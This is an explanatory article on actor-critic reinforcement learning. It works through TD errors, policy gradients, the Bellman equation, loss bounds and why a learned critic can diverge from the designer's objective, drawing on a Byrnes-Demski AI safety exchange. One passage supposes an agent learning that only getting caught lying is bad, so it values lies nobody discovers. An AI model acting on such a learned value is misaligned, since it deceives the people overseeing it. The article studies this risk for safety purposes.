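# Actor-critic reinforcement learning and the risk that the critic replaces the true objective

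## How an actor and a critic divide the work

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to make higher scores more common. Unlike the right answers provided in supervised learning, a score only measures how well things went, so the program has to find better actions by trying them. Actor-critic methods are a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms that divide the program into two learned parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much score is still to come. The actor learns from both these estimates and the scores themselves. Engineers use actor-critic methods to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models.

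A critic learns to predict scores, and its predictions may come to depend on something that merely accompanied high scores during training. An actor that learns from such a critic can end up pursuing that instead of what the designer intended. The seriousness of this risk depends on details of the algorithm, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The terms, on a cart and a pole

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes one of the first actor-critic systems. Its task was to keep a pole upright on a cart, to which the pole was hinged, by pushing the cart left or right.

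The state describes the situation at one moment. Here it is where the cart is, how fast it is rolling, how far the pole leans and how fast it is tipping. An action is a push to the left or to the right. The policy, also called the actor, is the rule that turns a state into a probability for each action. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi(a\mid s)$.

The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number at each step of training. Suppose that the designer's rule pays 1 for every moment the pole is still up and 0 once it has fallen, at which point the attempt ends. A single reward says almost nothing about whether a push was wise, since a badly tilted pole also earns 1 until it hits the cart. What matters is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on:

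$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives one step later is worth nine tenths as much. At this discount, a pole that stays up for five more steps brings a return of about 4.1, and one that never falls brings 10.

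Returns vary from one attempt to the next because the policy picks its pushes at random and the environment may add disturbances. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average return from that state under a given policy. It depends on the policy, so the same ten-degree lean has a much higher value for a skilled balancer than for a clumsy one. The average return from taking a particular action first and then following the policy is written $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Both are forms of the true value function. They are "true" in the sense that the reward function, discount factor, environment and policy determine them, whether or not anyone knows them. Newcomers often confuse reward with value, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among its practical pitfalls.

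The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the pole leans right and the policy pushes left or right with equal probability. A push to the right leads to an average return of 4, and a push to the left leads to 1. The state's value is then 2.5, so the right push has an advantage of 1.5 and the left push −1.5. A learner that had these two numbers could shift its probabilities toward the right push.

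The actor does not know the true value function, so it relies on the critic, a learned estimate of that function. The critic is usually a neural network today and is written $\hat V(s)$, where the hat marks an estimate. Barto (1995) points out in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that such prediction is possible only because situations tend to recur, so a prediction amounts to a recollection of what followed similar situations before.

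Barto's "critic" had two components, a fixed one that assigns the reward and an adaptive one that learns to predict it. Later writers mostly use the word for the adaptive component alone and call the fixed one the reward function. Barto also warned against equating the actor with the whole animal or machine. His diagram of a hypothetical animal shows both the actor and the critic inside the animal.

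### One update, step by step

The actor and the critic can both learn after every action. Suppose the pole leans to the right and the critic's estimate for this state is 2. Under the reward rule above, this means the pole should fall after about two more moments.

The actor samples an action from its probabilities, say a push to the right. The environment then returns a reward and a next state. The reward is 1 because the pole is still up. In the new state, the pole leans less, and the critic's estimate for this state is 3.

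There are now two assessments of the original state. The old one was 2. The new one consists of the reward that has actually arrived plus the discounted estimate for where things stand now: $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$. The difference between them is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s) = 1 + 0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 1.7$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The critic moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the new assessment. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the original state becomes $2 + 0.1 \times 1.7 = 2.17$. The actor uses the same 1.7. The error is positive, things went better than the critic had estimated, and so the actor makes a push to the right more likely the next time the pole leans this way. A negative error would make it less likely, and an error of zero would leave the actor alone.

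Suppose instead that the push leaves the pole tipping faster, so the critic's estimate for the next state is 0.5. The reward is still 1 because the pole is still up, but the error is now $1 + 0.45 - 2 = -0.55$, and the actor makes the push less likely. The push now counts as bad instead of good solely because the critic's estimate of the next state is lower.

Barto divided the error this way, using terms from psychology. The reward is primary reinforcement, and the change in the critic's estimate, $\gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, is secondary reinforcement. In the first version of the example, primary reinforcement contributes 1 and secondary reinforcement contributes 0.7.

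The critic's part of the update may look circular, since it corrects one guess by means of another. The usual name for this is bootstrapping: using the critic's own estimate of a later state in place of the rewards that actually follow. The justification starts from a property of correct values. Write out the return from one moment and the return from the next, and the first turns out to be one reward plus $\gamma$ times the second. True values therefore satisfy

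$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over what may happen next. The converse also holds, less obviously: estimates that satisfy this condition in every state are the correct ones. The temporal-difference error measures by how much a pair of neighbouring estimates violates the condition, and each update shrinks the violation. The new assessment is usually somewhat better than the old one because it contains one piece of real data, the reward. Barto compared it to the blind "being led by the slightly less blind".

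### The formula behind the actor's update

"Make the action more likely" needs a precise meaning when the actor is a network with millions of adjustable numbers. The policy gradient supplies it:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ (theta) stands for all of the actor's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they produce. $J(\theta)$ is the quantity to increase, the average return of that policy from the start of an attempt. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises a quantity fastest, so the left side is the direction that raises average return fastest. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", and the missing constant only rescales the step. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is an average over the states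 and actions that the current policy produces. With discounting, earlier moments count for more in this average. $A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)$ is the advantage, and $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction that makes action $a$ more probable in state $s$.

The formula adjusts the actor's parameters to make the chosen action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the adjustment. On average, these adjustments lead to higher returns.

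Suppose the actor has one preference number for each push, left and right. It converts these to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each preference and dividing each result by their sum. Both preferences start at 0, so each push has probability one half. The gradient of the log-probability of a right push is 0.5 for the right preference and −0.5 for the left one. With the error of 1.7 as the advantage and a step size of 0.1, the update adds $0.1 \times 1.7 \times 0.5 = 0.085$ to the right preference and subtracts the same amount from the left one. This raises the probability of pushing right from 50 to about 54 per cent.

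Changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, and computing that effect requires a model of the environment. Surprisingly, the policy gradient theorem shows that the formula for the direction of improvement needs no term for this effect. Samples from the agent's own behaviour are enough to estimate the direction, provided that something supplies the advantage.

The temporal-difference error can fill that place because, if the critic matched the true value function exactly, the error's average for a given state and action would equal the advantage:

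$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s) \mid s,a\,\right] = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) = A^\pi(s,a)$$

A real critic does not match exactly, and then the actor follows an approximation of the gradient, good or bad according to the critic.

### Why not wait for the real return?

An actor can learn directly from the environment's rewards, without a critic to estimate value. Ronald Williams's algorithm REINFORCE, published in 1992, does this. The agent plays a whole episode with a fixed policy. For each action, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed to get the return, then changes the actor's parameters in proportion to that return times $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The average update points in the direction of the true gradient, and with suitably shrinking steps the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

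REINFORCE learns from noisy returns. Suppose the agent makes the same push twice, with the pole at the same lean. The first time, the pole stays up for five more moments, for a return of 4.1. The second time, it stays up for forty, for a return of 9.9. Nearly all of the difference may come from later pushes, but REINFORCE credits each return in full to this push. Averaging out the errors can take a great many attempts. A critic that has averaged over those attempts gives a steadier estimate of the return from the state the push led to.

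REINFORCE also cannot learn until an episode ends, and some tasks never end. A method that waits for a distant outcome to correct its predictions must store every prediction, and the inputs behind it, until the outcome arrives. The temporal-difference error can be computed from just two consecutive time steps. Many algorithms compromise by adding up real rewards for several steps and then using the critic's estimate for the rest.

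Delay matters most where reward comes only at the end. In Barto's example, a monkey must reach for a morsel of food, pick it up and bring it to its mouth, and it gets no reward until it tastes the food. If only immediate reward strengthened an action, the monkey would never learn to reach. Assuming that the taste gives a reward of 1, that rewards are not discounted, and that the critic's predictions all start at zero and move halfway towards each new assessment, the temporal-difference errors over successive successful trials are as follows.

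| Successful trial | Error after reaching | Error after picking up | Error after bringing to mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

In the first trial only the last movement earns any credit. The critic then has a positive estimate for the moment just before the taste, so in the second trial reaching that moment already counts as good news, and the movement that led there gains credit. By the third trial credit has travelled back to the reach. The error at the taste itself fades, because the food no longer exceeds the estimate. Learning stops when the critic predicts every stage correctly and all the errors are zero. (Barto's interest in this pattern was biological: the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys shifts from the reward to earlier signals in much the same way.)

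The actor responds only to the signal that arrives right after each action, but it still learns behaviour that is rewarded much later, because the critic includes its estimate of later rewards in that signal. REINFORCE guarantees that the average update points in the right direction, however noisy the individual updates are. The actor loses this guarantee because its signal depends on the critic, which is also learned and can be wrong.

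### From 1977 to the convergence proofs

Barto names Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which learned from predictions of later success, as a precursor of the learned critic. *An adaptive optimal controller for discrete-time Markov environments* (Witten, 1977) contains one of the earliest algorithms that researchers now count as actor-critic. In a Markov environment, the present state contains everything that bears on what comes next.

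The field took its vocabulary from the 1983 pole-balancing system of Barto and colleagues. They built it from two simple adaptive units, each loosely modelled on a neuron. The actor searched for good pushes, while the critic learned an evaluation of the cart and pole that was more informative than the reinforcement signal alone. Richard Sutton developed the critic's learning rule further in his 1984 doctoral thesis, and in 1988 he named the wider class of such rules temporal-difference methods.

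During the 1990s most researchers turned to methods with no separate actor, which learn a value for every action and usually pick the action with the highest value. Actor-critic methods returned at the end of the decade with a firmer theory. Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis derived the policy gradient theorem in 1998. Sutton, David McAllester, Satinder Singh and Yishay Mansour derived it independently, and in a 2000 paper they showed that a learned approximation can replace the true action values without changing the gradient, if its form is compatible with the actor's. Under that condition, a suitable algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy.

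Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed algorithms in which the actor and critic learn at the same time. This is difficult because the true value function depends on the policy, so every change to the actor changes what the critic should predict. They made the critic learn quickly and the actor slowly, so that the policy stays almost constant while the critic adapts. They also found that the critic's features, the quantities from which it computes its estimate, should cover a certain set determined by the actor's design. The critic needs to capture only the part of the value function that affects the actor's next change. The journal version, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, states and proves two convergence results.

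These results apply to linear critics, which are weighted sums of chosen features. The networks in current use are not linear, and Bista lists as one of the field's practical pitfalls the assumption that convergence proved for small tables of values carries over to neural networks. The proofs therefore show why the design is sensible, but they do not guarantee that any particular critic in a large system is reliable.

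### The chain from designer to actor

The update rule does not refer to what the designer wants. That goal influences the actor's behaviour through a chain of five links, and errors can arise at each connection between them.

1. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the cart, that is an upright pole, and presumably also a cart that does not batter the ends of its track.
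2. The reward function is the rule that stands for this objective in training. The rule above pays 1 for each moment the pole is up and is silent about the track.
3. The true value function follows from the reward function, the discount factor, the environment and the current policy. It is a mathematical fact about them, and in any task of interest nobody can look it up.
4. The critic is an estimate of that function, learned from the states the agent happened to visit.
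5. The actor is the policy that results from many small changes, each with a size and sign that depend on a reward and on the critic's estimates.

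## What a critic should estimate and why it falls short

A critic is correct when its estimates equal the true value function, whether or not the reward function captures what the designer wanted. An agent can therefore behave in ways that nobody wanted even when its critic is correct. It can also behave badly because its critic is wrong, despite a well-chosen reward function. These problems need different fixes, so it helps to examine each step from designer to actor separately.

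### Four gaps

The first gap is between the intended objective and the reward function. The cart's reward includes no term for the ends of the track. If ramming the buffer there happens to jolt the pole upright, a policy that rams it repeatedly earns full reward, and a critic that predicts a high return for ramming is correct. This is reward misspecification, and the fix is a different reward function, such as one that penalizes collisions.

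In *My AGI Threat Model*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) calls this the outer alignment problem. He adds that engineers also reward things they do not care about for their own sake. For example, a novelty bonus makes an agent explore, but it also affects the values the agent learns, and Byrnes thinks its effects on behaviour are very hard to predict.

The next gap is between the reward function and the true value function, which also depends on the discount factor and the policy. Either of these can make a correct critic assign a higher value to something the designer would not choose. Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel worth 10 by walking five steps along a ledge, or one worth 7 by crossing the floor. During training the robot takes some random steps to explore, which gives each step on the ledge a one-in-ten chance of a fall that ends the attempt with nothing. Ignoring discounting,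 the ledge is worth $10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.9$ under this exploring policy, so a correct critic assigns the floor a higher value. But the designer cares about the policy used after training, when the random steps stop and the ledge is worth 10.

The critic differs from the true value function because of estimation error. Suppose the cart spent nearly all of its training near the middle of the track. Close to the right-hand end, the critic estimates 8 for a slight lean to the right, as it would in the middle. But the cart has no room there to roll under the pole, so the average return is 2. The reward function is fine and the true value is well defined, so the error is in the critic's estimate.

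Finally, the actor may not do what the critic rates highest. Suppose the critic correctly values a push to the right at 4 and a push to the left at 1, but the actor still pushes left three times in ten because each update changes its probabilities only slightly. This lag lowers the return. If the critic had overrated the push to the right, the same lag would have limited the damage, so the actor's lag can partly hide the critic's error.

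### How discounting can change the goal

Even a discount factor as close to 1 as 0.99 shrinks a reward 300 steps away to $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$ of its size, so a reward of 10 at that distance counts for about 0.49. An agent that maximises discounted return should therefore choose an immediate reward of 1 instead. The two rewards count equally when the larger one is about 229 steps away.

If the reward of 10 is for finishing a job and the reward of 1 is for a minor success along the way, the discount factor has in effect made the minor success the agent's goal. This happens even though the reward function ranks the two correctly, and the critic may be flawless. More training only strengthens the agent's preference for the minor success. With a discount factor of 0.999, the distant reward counts for 7.4, and the agent prefers to finish the job.

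Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, describe a more extreme case, in which the only objective is to reach a goal state. With a small enough discount factor, a policy that heads straight for the goal has almost the same value as one that never arrives. If the goal pays 1 and lies 100 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9, the difference is about 0.00003. An estimation error too small to notice could erase this difference. Singh and Yee advise choosing the payoffs and the discount factor with such small numerical errors in mind.

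### Why the critic should not copy the reward function

One might expect an ideal critic to agree with the reward function. It should not, as the cart shows.

Suppose the critic copied the reward and assigned every upright state a value of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the temporal-difference error after any push that leaves the pole standing would be $1 + 0.9 \times 1 - 1 = 0.9$, whether the push steadied the pole or started it falling. After the push that drops the pole, the error would be $0 - 1 = -1$. The actor would reinforce every push except the last, including the pushes that had made the fall unavoidable.

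Byrnes and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued over this point in the comments under *My AGI Threat Model*. The post describes a hypothetical future agent with a learned model of the world, a learned value function and a planner. Byrnes had written that the value function would differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever the programmers feed it, such as the state of a button or a camera picture. The value function takes the concepts in the agent's model of the world. An agent can therefore like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, even though its reward function has nothing to do with that idea. It also cannot like a pattern in its input that it has never conceived of, even if the pattern would bring reward.

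Demski replied that this difference was irrelevant, since nobody wants the two functions to be equal. The value function should instead solve the equation that the reward function and the world together define. He gave the example of a reward for being high up. The top of a slide earns a high reward, but its value is low because the agent will soon be at the bottom.

Byrnes described a case in which he thought the value function and the reward function should coincide. A planner imagines a whole future, such as a trip to the shop that ends with eating candy, and the value function grades it. Demski answered that even then the reward function gives a number for each moment, while the value function gives one number for the whole future. That number should also cover what comes after the imagined stretch, such as the slump after the candy. If the planner had access to the reward function, it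 could add up the rewards along the imagined future and would hardly need a separate value function. Byrnes accepted the correction, and the post now compares the value function with the "(sum of the) reward function".

Demski was right about the definition, though even the amended wording is a little loose, since it should specify an expected, usually discounted sum under a particular policy. Byrnes's remark about inputs still helps explain the critic's errors, because a critic whose inputs leave out something the return depends on cannot become correct, however long it trains.

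### The Bellman equation

The equation that Demski had in mind takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. It is the consistency condition behind the temporal-difference error, with the averages written out:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition. The inner sum averages over the possible next states, and the outer sum averages over the policy's possible actions. Each state has its own equation.

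A cart with just two live states shows how this works. The pole is either steady or tilting. From steady, a good push keeps it steady and a bad one leaves it tilting. From tilting, a good push makes it steady again and a bad one drops it, which ends the attempt. The reward is 1 if the pole is still up after the push, the discount factor is 0.9, and the policy picks good and bad pushes by tossing a coin. The equations are

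$$V(\text{steady}) = 1 + 0.9\left[\tfrac12 V(\text{steady}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{tilting})\right]$$

$$V(\text{tilting}) = \tfrac12\left[1 + 0.9\,V(\text{steady})\right]$$

and their solution is about 3.53 for steady and 2.09 for tilting.

For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average over them:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\,\bigr]$$

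$V^*$ is the optimal value function. With the same reward function as before, the best policy on the small cart always makes the good push and never drops the pole, so both states are worth 10. A critic that estimates the value of the tilting state as 2.09 is exactly right for the coin-tossing policy but far too low for the best policy.

### Good on average, or never badly wrong?

A learned critic rarely solves the Bellman equation exactly, so any practical standard has to allow some error. Later in the same exchange, Demski proposed that the critic's predictions should be reliably good. By this he meant that they should be good on average and also have at most a very low probability of being catastrophically bad.

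Suppose a critic is exactly right in every state except one, which the training policy visited once in every 10,000 steps. That state's true value is −100, because something expensive breaks there, but the critic estimates 10. Averaged over visits, the critic's error is $110 / 10{,}000 = 0.011$. A second critic that is wrong by 0.05 in every state has an average error more than four times as large.

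Now put the agent at a fork. One action leads to the rare state and the other to a state worth 8. An actor that takes the action with the highest estimate will, with the first critic, compare 10 with 8 and break the equipment every time it reaches the fork. With the second critic, the rare state comes out near −100 and the actor takes the 8. The state was rare only because the old policy seldom went there, and the critic's error is what makes it common. (An error in the other direction would have been much cheaper. If the state were really worth 10 and the critic put it at −100, the actor would avoid it and lose 2.)

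Demski's standard correctly rejects the first critic, but the example shows that parts of the standard need to be more precise. "Very low probability" has to be defined relative to a policy. One visit in 10,000 might count as very low under the training policy, but the actor that follows this critic goes to the bad state whenever it reaches the fork.

Demski also sketched a formal version, which he admitted was rough, requiring the critic to be closer to the true value function than any catastrophic modification of that function is. Whether a critic passes depends on how distance is measured. By average error, the critic with one terrible estimate is 0.011 from the truth, so the harmless critic, at 0.05, fails. By largest error in any state, the critic with the terrible estimate is 110 from the truth and the harmless critic is still at 0.05. The harmless critic then passes easily, because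 a modification would have to shift at least one estimate by 54 or more to make the fork go wrong.

Byrnes was not sure that closeness to the true function was the right framing. Engineers could build an agent that does nothing whenever every available action has an expected value below zero. Its critic would have to value every catastrophic action below zero but could be badly wrong about much else. The fork example partly supports him, because an estimate of −5 for the rare state would be wrong by 95 but would do no harm.

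### How much a small error can cost

There is a guarantee for critics whose largest error is small. Singh and Yee considered tasks with finitely many states and actions, and an actor that is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose every estimate lies within $e$ of the optimal value. Then, from any starting state, the greedy actor loses at most

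$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{greedy}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best possible policy. The result tightens an earlier bound by Dimitri Bertsekas by a factor of $\gamma$.

The greedy actor picks a worse action only if the critic's estimates make it look at least as good as the best one. In the worst case, the critic underestimates the value of the state that follows the best action by $e$ and overestimates the value of the state that follows the chosen action by $e$. Both errors are multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$ because they concern the next state, so one choice can lose at most $2\gamma e$. The actor may make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses, $2\gamma e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots)$, gives the bound.

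With a discount factor of 0.99 and $e = 0.01$, each choice loses at most 0.0198 and the total loss is at most 1.98. Whether that is a lot depends on the task. If the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step, the best values are near 100 and a loss of 1.98 is about two per cent. If the only reward is 1 on completion, the agent can never lose more than 1, so the bound holds even for an agent that never completes the task.

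Because of the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, engineers also cannot simply raise the discount factor until distant goals count in full. With the same $e$, the bound is 0.18 at a discount factor of 0.9, 1.98 at 0.99 and 19.98 at 0.999. A discount factor close to 1 keeps the return closer to a goal in the far future, but it also allows small errors in the critic to do more damage.

The bound requires the largest error in any state, which is easy to forget because researchers usually report averages. Putting the average error of 0.011 from the previous example into the formula gives a maximum loss of 2.18. The actual loss at the fork is about 107, the difference between 8 and −100 discounted by one step. With the correct value of 110 for $e$, the formula gives 21,780, which is a valid bound but too loose to be useful.

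The guarantee can also greatly overstate the possible loss. On the two-state cart, the critic that is correct for the coin-tossing policy underestimates the optimal value of a tilting pole by 7.9, so the bound allows a loss of 142. But a greedy actor that uses this critic loses nothing. It makes the good push in both states, because steady has the higher estimate and a fall has no value. A greedy actor only needs the estimates to put the actions in the right order. A small enough maximum error guarantees that order wherever the best action is clearly ahead, but larger errors may also preserve it.

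Singh and Yee's main result assumes that the actor has access to the rewards and transition probabilities, so it can calculate what each action leads to. For the many critics that instead estimate the value of each action directly, they prove a bound of $2e/(1-\gamma)$, or 2 in the example. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a chapter of online lecture notes, also covers actors that don't always choose the critic's best-rated action. If the actor's choice falls short of that action by up to $\varepsilon$ in any state, the bound grows by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A shortfall of 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99 adds 1 to the possible loss.

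### Where the errors come from

None of these results provides a method for getting a good critic, and Singh and Yee noted that few theoretical guarantees existed for doing so. A critic's errors have several sources that need different remedies.

Scarce data is the simplest reason a critic falls short. A critic that has seen three returns from a state, 9, 10 and 2, will estimate the state's value at about 7 even if the long-run average is 4. Even plentiful data may not determine what the critic should learn. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying. If every lie in training was caught, the rewards fit "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" equally well, but the two give different values to a lie that nobody will discover. He also lists mistaken credit, in which the learning algorithm attributes a good or bad outcome to the wrong cause, as people do when they form superstitions.

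The critic's form can also limit its accuracy. Suppose it estimates value as a constant plus a weight times the pole's lean, with leans to the right counted as positive and leans to the left as negative. The true value drops on both sides of upright, which no choice of weight can reproduce. The best fit is close to a flat line, which gives a dangerous lean about the same value as no lean. A larger network would solve this particular problem.

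More data would not fix errors caused by hidden state. If the critic receives the pole's angle but not its angular velocity, it must assign the same value to a pole that is falling and one that is coming back up through the same angle. If the true values are 1 and 9 and the two cases are equally common, the critic's best estimate is 5, which is wrong by 4 each time. More data only brings its estimate closer to 5. This is the most ordinary form of the input mismatch Byrnes describes.

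The policy also changes during training. When the coin-tossing policy on the small cart learns to balance the pole expertly, the true value of a tilting pole rises from 2.09 to 10, but a critic that has not caught up still estimates values for the old policy.

Finally, bootstrapping passes errors back from one state to the states before it. With a discount factor of 0.9, an estimate that is 10 too high makes the estimate for the previous state 9 too high, and the one before that 8.1 too high. Real rewards from the later state normally correct the error at its source. If the agent never visits that state, the error can remain in all the estimates that depend on it.

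### Why a small Bellman error proves little

An engineer would like to know the critic's value error, which is the distance between its estimate and the true value. Nobody can look up the true values, but the engineer can check how well the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation. The difference between the equation's two sides is called the Bellman error.

Demski's test is a sound definition of a correct critic, because if the Bellman error is zero in every state, so is the value error. It works much less well as a measurement. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a version of Singh and Yee's guarantee that uses the largest error in the Bellman optimality equation and divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest Bellman error of 0.01, this guarantees only that the greedy actor loses no more than 198.

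Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found two reasons for the weak connection. Both already appear when the policy is fixed and the critic only has to evaluate it. The first is cancellation. Write $\Delta$ for the value error of an action value and $\Delta'$ for the value error at the next step. The Bellman error is then

$$\Delta - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta']$$

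so errors in the same direction largely cancel. Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a critic whose estimates are all 100 too high. Its Bellman error is $100 - 99 = 1$. Another critic, whose estimates are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, also has an average Bellman error of about 1. The two look equally good by this measure, though one is a hundred times further from the truth. In general, Fujimoto and colleagues prove, an average Bellman error of 1 at this discount factor fits an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

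The second reason is missing data. Suppose that all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and that the data contain a single step, from state A to state B. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that gives 99 to A and 100 to B satisfies the Bellman equation on that step, because $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$. So does one that gives 990 and 1,000. The data don't show what happens after B, so infinitely many wrong solutions have zero Bellman error.

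To test whether this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to evaluate an expert policy on each of five simulated robot tasks. They had trained the expert policies beforehand with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, and obtained nearly true values by running them and recording their returns. One method of training the critic minimised the Bellman error directly, so it could adjust the estimates on both sides of the equation. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, adjusted only the estimate for the present step and took the estimate for the next step from an older copy of the critic. The data came either from the expert policy itself or from increasingly noisy versions of it. The results for the simulated humanoid follow, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

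| Noise in the data | Direct method: Bellman error (squared) | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error (squared) | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate than the direct method on every noisy data set in all five tasks. At the highest noise level, the direct method's critic had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller but was about six times less accurate. The direct method had lowered the Bellman error in part by changing its estimates for actions that the data did not contain.

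Fitted Q-evaluation has no special protection against missing data. It improves when its estimates for unseen actions are accurate enough, so the network has to generalise well while it is still learning. Sometimes it doesn't, as on the one-legged hopper with a noise level of 0.4, where the value error was 0.40. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimises is also no better a guide to accuracy than the Bellman error.

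Bellman error can still be useful. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, with data from the policy under evaluation and among critics trained by the same method, lower Bellman error was strongly associated with lower value error. An actor-critic algorithm that learns only from its current policy is in a fairly similar situation, but the experiments were simpler than ordinary training because the simulators had no randomness and the policy stayed fixed. It is safer to run the policy and compare the critic's estimates with the returns that follow, as the researchers did. However, this check covers only the states that the policy reaches, so it would probably have missed the one terrible estimate in the earlier example until an actor had already gone there.

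Even the value error can be a poor guide to behaviour. A critic whose estimates are all 100 too high has a large value error, but it ranks the actions correctly, so a greedy actor that follows it still picks the best ones. An error of only 1 in the value of a single action can change the ranking and make the actor pick a worse action.

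## When errors in the critic change what the actor learns

A critic's error about an action does harm only if it changes what the actor learns, which depends on how the algorithm uses the critic's estimates. Five uses are common.

1. Baseline: the algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate for the present state from the return that followed, which reduces noise in the actor's updates.
2. Bootstrapped estimate: the algorithm puts the critic's estimate for a later state in place of the rewards that actually follow it.
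3. Function to climb: the actor shifts its action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, so it moves towards any action that the critic overrates.
4. Evaluator while acting: the agent compares several candidate actions or plans and takes the one with the highest estimate, so an error affects behaviour at once, with no further training.
5. Reward: engineers use the critic's output as the reward for a learner, and the critic's errors become part of the return that this learner maximises.

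The critic supplies two terms in the temporal-difference error, $r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$. It supplies the baseline, $\hat V(s)$, and the bootstrapped estimate, $\hat V(s')$. An error in the baseline only changes how noisy the actor's updates are, but an error in the bootstrapped estimate can train the actor to take a worse action.

### Why a wrong baseline leaves the average update alone

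Suppose REINFORCE subtracts some number $b(s)$ from the return before it updates the actor. The number may depend on the state but not on the action. Averaged over the actions the policy might take in that state, the subtracted part of the update is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

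In the first step, the probabilities cancel because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any values of the actor's parameters. The proof does not require $b(s)$ to be accurate.

The earlier leaning pole example illustrates this for single updates. Pushing right gives a return of 4, pushing left gives 1, and the policy picks each half the time. The table shows the change in the actor's preference for pushing right, before multiplication by the step size.

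| Baseline | Change after a right push | Change after a left push | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 (the true value) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | −48 | 49.5 | 0.75 |

With the true value as the baseline, every update is the same, so there is no noise. With a baseline of 100, a right push makes the next right push much less likely, even though it was the better action, and only the equally large updates after left pushes offset this. The average update has a size of 0.75, and the learner would need more than 4,000 samples before the typical error in its estimate of that average fell to the same size. A very bad baseline can therefore ruin a short training run, but it cannot consistently push the actor towards the wrong action.

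The baseline must not depend on the action, but this condition is easy to break by accident. If the baseline were 4 for a right push and 1 for a left push, every difference would be zero and the actor would learn nothing. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that something similar happens if an algorithm trains the critic on a new batch of data before computing the actor's updates from that batch. A critic that fitted the batch perfectly would make every temporal-difference error zero, so their algorithm updates the actor first.

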